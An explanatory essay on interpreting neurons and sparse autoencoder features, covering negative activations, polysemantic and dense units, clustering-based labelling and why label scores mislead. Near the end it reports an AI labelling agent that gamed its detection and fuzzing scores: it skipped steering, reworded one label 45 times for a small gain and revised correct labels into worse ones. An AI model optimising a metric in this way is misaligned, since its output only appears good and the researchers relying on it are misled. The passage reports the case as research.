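Case studies can't show whether a model depends on negative values. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests this by removing some of them. The removed values are pre-activations, the inputs to Swish or GELU, and are easily confused with activations.

In an older, ungated model such as Pythia, a neuron has one pre-activation, and a negative pre-activation always leads to a small negative activation. In a gated model, the pre-activation is the gate input, w_gate · x. The researchers set negative gate inputs to zero. Since Swish(0) is 0, this changes the activations in the last two rows of the table above from +0.54 and −0.54 to zero. The second row keeps its large activation of −2.64 because its gate input is positive.

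They applied the change to a small group that they call Wasserstein neurons. To find them, they ran text from Wikipedia through the model, collected each neuron's pre-activations, rescaled these to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the result and a normal distribution. This distance is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs, and in models without ReLU their distributions differ from a normal distribution mainly on the negative side.

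The main tests were BLiMP and TSE, two collections of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers also needed to rule out general damage. As one control, they made the same change to an equal number of random neurons. As another, they changed the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, and kept adding more until perplexity was as high as in the main experiment. This took between 20% and 50% of the neurons in every layer, depending on the model, compared with 1% in the main experiment. The accuracies, in percent, were:

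| Model and test | Unchanged | Top 1% Wasserstein neurons | Perplexity-matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

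In Llama and Mistral, the change to the Wasserstein neurons lowered accuracy on TSE almost to chance, while neither control lowered it. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading in Llama, the same change lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the matched control. So in these models the negative pre-activations of a few neurons matter especially for grammar.

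The result for Qwen is weaker. Its grammar scores fell less, and it lost about 2 points on the other eight tests under both conditions, so there is less reason to think the effect is specific to grammar in every model.

In further tests on Llama, the change to the negative values made determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles harder to predict, compared with the matched control, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The early layers were the most sensitive. Changing only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20 points on one kind of TSE sentence, which tests words such as "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation nearby.

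The sign of the values also mattered. Reversing the negative outputs of Swish in the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons, without changing their size, raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Removing the positive values did less damage than this but more than removing the negative ones, so the positive side still carries most of the information.

One neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows how a model could use small negative values. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs, such as "for" and "the", to which the neuron gives very different pre-activations. Of the ten most sharply separated pairs, most involved function words, and eight had two negative pre-activations. GELU turns a pre-activation of −0.5 into about −0.15 and one of −3 into about −0.004, so later layers can still distinguish the two.

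Someone who read only this neuron's top examples would learn nothing about that distinction. Even an explainer given the negative values might struggle, because it would look for what the texts have in common, while the neuron is useful for telling them apart. "Separates prepositions from determiners" would be a better label for such a neuron than any list of things it fires on.

Kong and colleagues didn't examine any labels, so they don't show how often explainers miss such distinctions. Their experiment also leaves large negative activations like the one in neuron 9005 in place, so it doesn't show that these matter. The best argument that they do is the symmetry of the formula, which implies that if a strong positive activation changes the model's output, so does an equally strong negative one.

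### Why features have no negative side

Sparse autoencoder features normally can't have negative activations, because the encoder's last step removes them. A feature therefore can't add the opposite of its decoder direction, but it can still suppress tokens, because the direction itself lowers the probability of some of them whenever the feature fires.

*AbsTopK* (2025) argues that restricting features to non-negative activations is a poor fit for concepts with two opposite ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. An ordinary autoencoder has to use two separate features for such a concept or lose one end. Features that point in nearly opposite directions can therefore be two halves of one concept, although their labels won't show this.

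AbsTopK, the proposed alternative, keeps the k values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. Suppose an encoder computes the values 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.2, and k is 2. The usual TopK method keeps the two largest values, 3 and 1, and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5. The second feature then has a negative activation, so it needs a label that describes both its positive and negative activations.

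It is unclear whether allowing negative activations makes a better autoencoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK in Pythia 160M and an image model. This contradicts the earlier results, and the paper suggests that differences in training procedures may be the reason. For now, nearly all the features that people look up activate only positively, so missing negative labels are mainly a problem for neurons.

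### One label for each sign

For neurons, the obvious remedy is to have the explainer write two labels, one from the most positive examples and one from the most negative. If the explainer also uses vocabulary projection, it must reverse the token list for the negative label, because a neuron that fires negatively promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

Avrahamy and colleagues do something similar with weights. In a gated neuron, w_gate determines whether the neuron fires and, when the gate is open, w_in determines the sign of its activation. They therefore combine the descriptions of all the gate directions with those of the w_in directions for one sign, then repeat this for the other sign.

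A test on 20 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B compared split labels with unsplit ones. A language model read texts on which a neuron fired and chose between two versions of the neuron's label. On positive activations, the split labels won 78.3% of their comparisons, and the version that combined everything won 35.0%. On negative activations, the figures were 57.5% and 37.5%.

The same idea worked less well for labels based on activating texts, where the split version also received lists of projected tokens. Its win rate on positive activations was 67.5%, against 57.5% for a single combined label, but on negative activations it was 47.1%, against 61.8%. The cause is hard to identify because the test covered 20 neurons and made two changes at once. The projected tokens may have misled the explainer, or some neurons may have had no clear negative side to describe.

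Writing and testing two labels per neuron also takes twice as much work, and if most neurons are lopsided, many of the second labels will describe weak and incoherent activations. It would take less work to compare the largest positive and negative activations first, label the larger side, and add a second label only if the other side is also strong and its examples have something in common. Neuron 9005 would then get both labels, starting with the one about time.

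## Units with several meanings and units that fire almost everywhere

A neuron with strong positive and negative activations needs two labels. Polysemantic units, which fire on several unrelated concepts, can need several labels for their positive activations alone. Other units are dense, meaning that they fire on more than 10% of all tokens. A dense unit's examples therefore seem to have little in common, even if the unit does only one thing.

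Labels for both kinds of unit tend to be vague, which makes the two easy to confuse, but neither property implies the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. It is polysemantic, but it fires on only about 0.01% of tokens, far below the 10% that would make it dense. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe a feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that is dense but simple. It fires on 16% of tokens and affects whether the next token begins with R. Of the 100 tokens whose scores it changes most in one direction, 98 begin with R.

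### Why features still mix concepts

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to give each concept its own feature. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that mixing concepts can be the best solution for an autoencoder with a limited number of features, so a polysemantic feature is not necessarily a sign of poor training. They show this in a toy model where every input is a sum of perpendicular concept directions.

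Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two features. One option is to give B and C a feature each and leave A out. Another is to merge A and B into one feature and give C the other. The merged feature is exactly right when A and B occur together, but wrong when B occurs without A. Merging gives the smaller average error if

P(A and B) > P(B without A)

If B is present in 5% of inputs, in 3% with A and in 2% alone, merging is the better option because B occurs more often with A than without it. This condition can hold even for unrelated concepts, as long as A is present in more than half of all inputs.

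Real concepts are not perpendicular or simply on or off, so the exact condition won't hold in a real autoencoder. If the mechanism does carry over, many mixed features will combine concepts that often appear in the same text. Their strongest examples will probably contain both concepts, and an explainer could easily label the feature by the setting those concepts share.

### How a single label fails

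Suppose that 80% of the activations of the Socrates and Los Angeles feature are on Socrates. The label "Socrates" then has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.8, because it names the dominant meaning and leaves out the other. An explainer could raise the recall to 1 by writing "names of people and places", but if such names make up 5% of all tokens and the feature fires on 0.01%, the precision falls to 0.002.

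Top-activating examples make the first error more likely, because they can all show the unit's stronger meaning. That error probably explains much of the low recall that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, where the inputs that a label missed usually formed a separate concept.

The second error is more likely when the snippets show several meanings and the explainer has to cover them all. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces such a label for a neuron in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. The label mentions "is", "be" and "it" in "declarative or imperative statements, explanations, descriptions, instructions", a description that fits almost any text.

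The short list "Socrates; Los Angeles" would have avoided both errors. But Paulo and colleagues' prompt forbids lists of possible interpretations, and an explainer allowed to write lists would still have to choose how many items to include.

### PRISM: sorting the examples first

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, divide a unit's examples into groups before giving them to the explainer. They run the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. They then take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%, because the strongest excerpts might all show the same meaning.

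Another model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its content, and the k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. It starts with five centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a label.

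Every unit therefore gets five labels, even if it has only one meaning. To tell units with one meaning from units with several, Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the five labels are. All five labels for one Gemma feature mentioned time, in different settings, so it counts as having a single meaning. The labels for a GPT-2 XL neuron varied much more, with a similarity of only 0.38. People who read the same clusters rated the neuron 0.40 on a scale from 0 (many meanings) to 1 (one meaning). This agreement supports the similarity measure but not the clusters, because people only rated clusters the algorithm had already drawn.

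OpenAI listed another neuron, in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, as possibly monosemantic. Its PRISM labels include "Indefinite articles" as well as numbers and time periods. Indefinite articles may be a second meaning that OpenAI missed, but "a" is close in meaning to "one", so the neuron may instead follow a single pattern that none of these labels captures.

Gemini writes ten texts that fit each label, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The label's score is the probability that a text written for it activates the unit more strongly than a random one, so a useless label scores about 0.5. The table shows averages over about 60 units per model. The single labels for GPT-2 XL come from OpenAI, and those for the other models are the combined labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

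| Units | Single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's advantage comes almost entirely from the last column, where the researchers pick the best of five labels after seeing the scores. Picking this way would raise the score even if the labels differed only by chance. If a unit had five meanings, all five labels should score well, but on average they did no better than a single label for GPT-2 XL and worse for the other three.

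Kopf and colleagues also tried other numbers of clusters on GPT-2 XL. With a single cluster, and so a single label, the score was 0.75, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's labels. Much of the improvement over OpenAI's labels must therefore come from the choice of excerpts or the newer explainer. With ten clusters, the best label rose to 0.88, but the average fell to 0.61. The researchers attribute the drop to the algorithm starting to split coherent patterns into fragments.

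PRISM may still find real second meanings. A label for a weaker meaning might be informative even if it lowers the average. One could test this by measuring what share of the unit's activations the five labels cover together and comparing that with the recall of a single label.

### NeuronScope: sorting statements about the examples

NeuronScope also gives a neuron several labels, but it clusters statements about the examples instead of the examples themselves. GPT-4o reads top-activating texts and writes long draft explanations that include every plausible cue. It then splits the drafts into separate statements, each beginning with words such as "This neuron activates when". An algorithm groups statements with similar meanings, without a preset number of groups. The statement closest to the centre of each group becomes the first version of a label.

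GPT-4o then revises each label for up to five rounds. In each round, it reads the earlier versions with their simulation scores and writes eight new candidates, and the best candidate goes forward.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B received 4.5 to 5.5 labels on average, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B received 2.2 to 2.5. These numbers may not be typical, because the researchers chose the neurons that fired most often. Revising the labels raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 18 of Gemma, for example, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619.

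This shows that revision helps, but not whether several labels are better than one, because both versions had the same number of labels. For that comparison, Liu and colleagues print the labels of five neurons next to single labels from an earlier method, but give no scores.

One of these neurons, in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, has a single label describing the names of American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Pullman, that often appear near the name of a university or state. NeuronScope's three labels describe the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. The last includes the other two, so these look like three guesses at the same meaning. All the cities in the single label are home to universities, so "American university towns" might cover everything.

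### When a cluster is a separate meaning

K-means finds five clusters in almost any collection of texts. Since PRISM compares whole excerpts, it tends to sort them by topic, even if the unit responds to the same word in all of them. A neuron that fired on "is" could get one cluster about football and another about cooking. The five labels about time were probably an artefact of this kind.

NeuronScope's clusters depend on both the content and the wording of GPT-4o's statements. Two statements are enough to form a cluster, so a mistaken guess that GPT-4o makes twice can become a label. One pattern can also easily appear under several labels. For example, another neuron in layer 5 received six labels, three of which concern the symbol "#" or the start of a code comment.

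A first check is to write texts that fit only one of the unit's labels. If they don't activate the unit, the cluster behind that label is not one of the unit's meanings. PRISM's scoring comes close to this check, but a text written for one label may also fit another.

Two labels can both pass a test and still describe parts of one pattern. The GPT-2 neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook", mostly after the word "on". Clustering would probably produce one label for days and another for technology companies, and texts containing "on Monday" or "on Facebook" would seem to confirm both. A more informative test would use "on stage" or "on Earth", which fit neither label, and sentences about Monday without "on" as close negative examples. If the neuron fired on the "on" phrases but not on the Monday sentences, a single label about words that follow "on" would be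 better.

It also helps to repeat the clustering with a different number of clusters, a different corpus or a different way of comparing texts. A real meaning should still appear after most of these changes.

How many meanings a unit has depends partly on how finely we divide concepts. Someone interested in time would treat cooking times and the length of a football match as one concept, while someone interested in cooking would treat them as two. Zhang and Wang therefore hold that we can judge whether a unit has a single meaning only relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail.

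### Polysemantic features among the most active

Zhang and Wang argue that explaining a model's behaviour in terms of features requires "atomic interpretable units". Each feature should stand for one concept, and each concept should have only one feature. The features should cover all the concepts, with none unused and few active at once.

Researchers usually check whether features have a single meaning by averaging a score over all of them. But some features account for much more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of feature i on an input x as its share of the total activation:

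ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

If three features are active with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers averaged each feature's dominance over many tokens, ranked the features and divided them into four equal groups.

Mistral 7B, a small language model, wrote a label of at most 15 words for each feature in a sample from each group. It then used each label to rank three new snippets with high, medium and low activations. An answer counts only if the whole order is correct, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

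Across more than 600 autoencoders, accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but 65% of the autoencoders had lower accuracy for the dominant features. The gap was about 5 points for the TopK design and absent for two others, JumpReLU and Gated. The researchers suspect that their settings for those two left too many features active.

An ordinary yes-or-no test can miss the gap. On two autoencoders, the ranking test showed differences of 11.8 and 9.5 points, but a yes-or-no test of the same features showed almost none. Zhang and Wang chose these two autoencoders because they had shown a gap, so we don't know how often a yes-or-no test misses one.

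A label may also rank snippets badly because it poorly describes a feature with only one meaning. The gap between dominant features and the others remained when the researchers allowed longer labels, compared features that fire equally often, or used GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and scorer. But the best evidence that dominant features are more polysemantic comes from artificial data with 128 known concepts, which required no judgments from a language model. In 71 of 105 autoencoders trained on these data, the most dominant features matched a single concept significantly less well than the other features did.

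Mencattini and colleagues give another reason to doubt that label scores detect polysemanticity. According to their theory, an autoencoder can be less polysemantic if it is allowed to use more features per input and make larger errors. They compared pairs of TopK autoencoders for Gemma in which one had tighter limits than the other. The one with tighter limits had the better label score in 89% of the pairs, the opposite of what the theory suggests. However, the theory concerns the best possible autoencoder within given limits, and a trained one may fall well short.

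Zhang and Wang also found the reverse of polysemanticity, where one function is split between several features. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model made the word "aim" more likely by about the same amount. Labels based on text would separate these features by grammatical role without showing that their effects are nearly the same.

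### Are dense features a training artefact?

A feature that fires rarely but very strongly can be dominant without being dense. But firing often also increases a feature's share of the activation. In the median autoencoder that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an average input, and in some autoencoders they supplied more than 30%.

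The usual labelling method is poorly suited to such features. Suppose a feature has a 10% chance of firing on each token, independently of the others. The probability that it does not fire anywhere in a 32-token snippet is 0.9³², or about 3%. If it fires on 30% of tokens, the probability is about 1 in 90,000. Real activations cluster, so snippets with no activations are somewhat more common, but the scorer will still have few of them to reject. The explainer also receives snippets in which many unrelated words are marked.

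Some researchers have concluded that dense features are by-products of training and have added a penalty to remove them. This view is natural because a sparse autoencoder is supposed to have features that rarely fire, and the text on which dense features fire looks incoherent. If the view is right, dense features don't need better labels, because there is nothing to describe.

Sun and colleagues tested it by removing the part of the activations that dense features represent and training again. They first trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense features. The directions of these features span a subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, we can remove it from an activation vector x by computing

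x′ = x − UUᵀx

The researchers then trained a new autoencoder on the reduced vectors. Almost no dense features came back, though they should have if the training procedure itself produced them. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features instead, and the new autoencoder again had many dense features. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features levelled off early in training, so longer training didn't remove them.

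So dense features depend on something in the model's own activations. The experiment doesn't show that whatever they depend on is meaningful, or that each dense feature captures one piece of it. The result would have been the same if the training procedure produced useless dense features only when the activations contained certain directions.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compare each feature i with every other feature j. Let eᵢ be the feature's encoder weights and dᵢ its decoder direction. Its antipodality score is

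sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

If the encoder weights of two features have a cosine similarity of −0.95 and their decoder directions have one of −0.98, the pair's score is the product, 0.93. Two nearly identical features would also score high, but the researchers found no such pairs. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in a second type of autoencoder.

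Since features can't have negative activations, two features may represent opposite ends of one scale. An explainer that is given each one separately might label one "opening words of sentences" and the other "nouns and full stops", when together they track how far into a sentence the token is.

### Six kinds of dense feature

Sun and colleagues then looked for the functions of dense features in published autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the features into six classes, each with its own automatic test.

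| Class | What the feature tracks or does | Test | Mainly found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Early layers; position in the whole text in all layers |
| Context-binding | Possibly the topic that is currently active | Steering changes the topic in the right direction over 75% of the time | Middle layers |
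| Nullspace | In some cases, how certain the model is of the next token | Over 20% of the encoder weights in directions that hardly affect token scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share an initial | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
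| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 | Function unknown |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a few features pass two tests. Altogether, the classes cover less than half of the dense features.

Text-based explainers can describe some units that fire almost everywhere better than others. A label that lists parts of speech is usually too broad to be useful, but it is correct for a meaningful-word feature. Alphabet features show no obvious pattern in the text they fire on, but projecting them onto the vocabulary makes their function clear.

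Position features are harder to explain. The tokens near the start of a paragraph can be any words, so an explainer that looks for shared words will either find none or report an incidental pattern, such as capital letters. A 32-token snippet may not include the start of the paragraph, and it can't show whether a token is the 50th or the 900th in the text. Lists of promoted tokens can't indicate position either. Yet the pattern is easy to find without a language model, by computing the correlation between activation and position.

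Neither snippets nor projected tokens reveal the role of nullspace features that control the model's certainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. A model can be uncertain after any word, so the snippets have nothing visible in common. The final matrix, W_U, maps these features' directions to nearly zero, so the projected tokens are mostly odd ones that rarely appeared in training.

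A direction that W_U ignores can still make the model less certain, because Gemma divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries before applying W_U. Suppose the vector has two entries and W_U uses only the first, so that token A's score is the first entry after this division and token B's score is its negative. The vector (3, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), so the scores are 1.41 and −1.41, and A gets a probability of 94%. With 4 in the second entry, (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), so the scores shrink to 0.85 and −0.85, and A's probability falls to 85%.

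Sun and colleagues found a pair of features whose combined activation closely follows the model's entropy. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but by much less when they held the divisor fixed, as expected from this mechanism. Other nullspace features had little or no effect on entropy, so nullspace features may serve more than one function.

### Features whose meaning may change with the text

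Some dense features in the middle layers, called context-binding features, fire on long runs of tokens about one subject, but the subject differs from text to text. They are the biggest challenge to the idea that a feature has a label at all. For example, layer 12 has a pair of opposite features. In one text, the first fired on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

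Sun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the first of these features many times, using five snippets each time. When the snippets came from the same text, the labels were specific, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" or "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When they came from different texts, the labels were as vague as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". A single label for a polysemantic unit is wrong in the same two ways, too specific or too vague, and here the choice of snippets alone determined which error occurred.

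To find out what the features do, the researchers gave Gemma the beginning of a text, at least 400 tokens long, and recorded the phrases on which each feature of a pair fired. Gemma continued the text three times, once normally and once steered towards each feature. To steer it, they removed both features' directions and added one back at twice its earlier strength. Gemini then judged whether each continuation was closer to the first feature's phrases or the second's, or whether this was unclear.

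When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for the pair that passed this test most clearly among the printed examples. So the features influence what the model writes about next.

They then repeated the judgements for the 11 pairs that had done best, but compared the continuations with phrases on which the features had fired in other texts. Gemini answered "unclear" in 53.1% to 79.8% of cases, depending on the pair, compared with 2.4% to 5.1% when the phrases came from the same text. For the casino pair, the rate rose from 4.3% to 71.1%.

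Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a storage slot whose content changes. As the model processes a text, it may bind each end of the direction to a different idea. Steering toward one end then brings back the idea bound to it in that text.

The experiment doesn't prove this, as they acknowledge, because the features could have a fixed meaning that is abstract and hard to put into words. Suppose one feature always marked a text's background facts and the other its latest news. Steering towards the first in a story about a casino would produce facts about the casino, and a judge who compared these with phrases about healthcare would still find the match unclear. Repeating the comparison with ordinary features that have a known, fixed meaning would help, as "unclear" answers should rise much less for them.

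If the binding account is right, a label that names a subject can't be correct for more than one text. A correct label would have to describe the feature's role, for instance "marks one of two ideas that the current text is about", and name the opposite feature. An explainer that looks for a shared topic won't write such a label, however many snippets it reads.

### What to do with a dense feature

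The evidence is strong enough to reject the view that dense features in general are training artefacts. Removing their subspace stops them from forming, and features for position, initial letters and certainty have functions that researchers can measure without a label.

The view may still be right about some of the rest. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy sums of sparser ones. Others may mix two real signals. Dense features are so often active together that an autoencoder can rebuild the same vectors from many different combinations of them, and training does little to favor the combination the model uses. For example, features that track position in a sentence often also track position in a paragraph, which would make them both dense and polysemantic.

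Anyone who labels features can check how often each one fires before showing snippets to an explainer. For features that fire more than 10% of the time, it makes sense to test for position, word class, initial letters and entropy first. Zhang and Wang note that EleutherAI's pipeline already measures how much information a feature's activation carries about a token's position, and handles positional features separately. If a dense feature passes none of these tests, "dense, function unknown" is a more accurate label than a list of the words in its strongest snippets.

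## Why biased labels still score well

Detection and fuzzing measure how well a label helps a scorer guess where the feature fires in one set of test snippets, and a misleading label can sometimes help very well. For example, "Dense, function unknown" may be the most accurate label for a feature, but it would score about 0.5 on detection, because a scorer can't use it to pick out any text. A list of words from the feature's strongest snippets would probably score higher.

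Labels can easily reach high average scores on such tests. Labels for random transformers scored about as well as labels for trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues saw only a slight drop when they left part of the autoencoder at random values. But we can't tell from averages whether a score can separate a good label from a bad one for the same feature.

### Experts with the lowest scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne studied this in late 2025 as part of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research. They began by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an autoencoder trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations in a sentence or two. It also had to fit edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and include any clear effect the feature had on the model's output.

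By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which the researchers call a lack of sensitivity. Another seven described the input of what appeared to be an output feature. Two were false, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". The other three were unclear or too long. One of these used 89 words to list weekdays and time ranges, which the researchers did in 14.

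With only 50 features, the 38% failure rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the researchers both set the criteria and applied them. Still, detection could not have caught many of these failures. A label for an output feature may predict where the feature fires without mentioning its effect, and detection does not penalize a label for being 89 words long.

The researchers then built an agent to write better labels. It could read snippets from any part of the activation range, look up the tokens a feature promotes, steer the model, write new sentences to test a guess, and score its own drafts. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which also wrote the Delphi labels and did all the scoring.

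For comparison, interpretability researchers wrote labels using Neuronpedia, where they could try their own prompts and steer the model. The table shows the average scores, in percent, for the 27 features with all three kinds of label.

| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| Fuzzing | 58.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Embedding | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
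| Average of the three | 67.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Number of features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The experts had more evidence than Delphi and tried to meet all the criteria, yet their labels scored only a little above chance on detection and fuzzing.

The agent had similar tools, but increasingly did whatever raised its score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. It seldom steered the model, even though steering was meant to reveal output features, because the results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. For one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain without investigating further. In several runs, it found a correct label partway through, then revised it into a worse one.

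A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried gamed the score.

The agent did fix some errors. Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", and the agent corrected this to nouns related to television. The researchers also found the agent's labels shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. Neither improvement shows in the averages. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, hundreds of times EleutherAI's 2024 estimate for the ordinary pipeline.

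### How a scorer shares the explainer's blind spot

A scorer is a good check on an explainer only if the two make different mistakes, but they usually work from the same kind of evidence. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, the explainer read ten snippets from the top of a feature's activation range, and the detection test used ten top-activating snippets and ten random ones. Both sets left out weak activations, so a label could fail to describe them without lowering its score. The weakness of labels written from top examples showed up only when Paulo and colleagues scored each activation decile separately.

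Testing a label on the same corpus that supplied its examples has a similar effect. Van der Ben and colleagues labelled one feature of Apertus 8B, a Swiss language model, from four different corpora. The labels described headings and titles in a mixed collection of text, physical properties of objects in web pages, the attribution of statements in Wikipedia, and assembly language in computer code. These labels have almost nothing in common, yet their detection scores were 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. Each label was tested only on snippets from its own corpus, so the scores could not show that the feature also fires on very different text.

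Random non-activating snippets make the test easier still. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested whether the word "video" was enough to activate one feature by writing sentences about music videos. They did not activate it, because the feature responds to recorded evidence. Suppose that the label "the word 'video'" nevertheless fits every activating snippet in a test, and let h be the share of non-activating snippets that also contain the word. The detection score is then

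½ × [1 + (1 − h)] = 1 − h/2

If one in 200 random snippets mentions a video, the label scores 0.9975. If half of the non-activating snippets are about music videos, the same label scores 0.75, and if all of them are, it scores 0.5.

The scorer may also share the explainer's weakness. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that current models are poor at spotting patterns of individual letters from a few examples, which would explain why Delphi missed the tokens ending in "u". A scorer with the same weakness might have trouble applying the correct label even when given it.

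Finally, a label with several conditions is harder to apply than a short one. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which scored 59%, described the feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

A difference in accuracy between the two labels can't explain that gap if both were scored on the same snippets. A detection score of 97.5% means the scorer correctly classified at least 95% of the activating snippets and at least 95% of the others. The human label also covers "so far", so a scorer that applied it correctly would have accepted nearly all the same activating snippets. It would have lost points only for non-activating snippets that contained "thus far" or "to date". Those phrases are rare in random text, so the score should have been about as high as Delphi's.

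Even with a perfect scorer, the fuller label could have gained at most 2.5 points, because its extra phrases could cover at most another 5% of the activating snippets and recall makes up half of the score.

The prompt's wording may have contributed. The detection prompt that van der Ben and colleagues reproduce introduces the label as "a certain feature of text", such as "male pronouns". Delphi's label is a noun phrase that fits this description. The human label instead describes when a unit activates, which could easily confuse a scorer that looks for a property of the whole snippet.

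### Poor scorers, poor features or poor labels

The "so far" example shows that the scorer was at fault at least once, and the embedding score suggests that it may often have been. This score only compares meanings, so no language model has to apply the label as a rule. The human labels scored 85.9%, almost the same as the labels from the other two methods, so they seem to have been about the right subject. However, the embedding score may be too crude to separate the three methods.

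Earlier studies also make it unlikely that scorers penalise labels just because people wrote them. EleutherAI found in 2024 that people and language models wrote similar labels, and in Paulo and colleagues' comparison the two sets of labels scored about the same. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts had investigated further and wrote more qualified labels. But extra detail doesn't always lower scores. Simulation scores for Apertus fell when van der Ben and colleagues limited labels to ten words.

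Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that the features themselves limit how high explanations can score. A feature's strongest examples often look clean, but its weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. If no sentence fits all of them, neither better tools nor a better explainer will produce a high score. They compared features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The scores below are averages of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, in percent.

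| Token concentration | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
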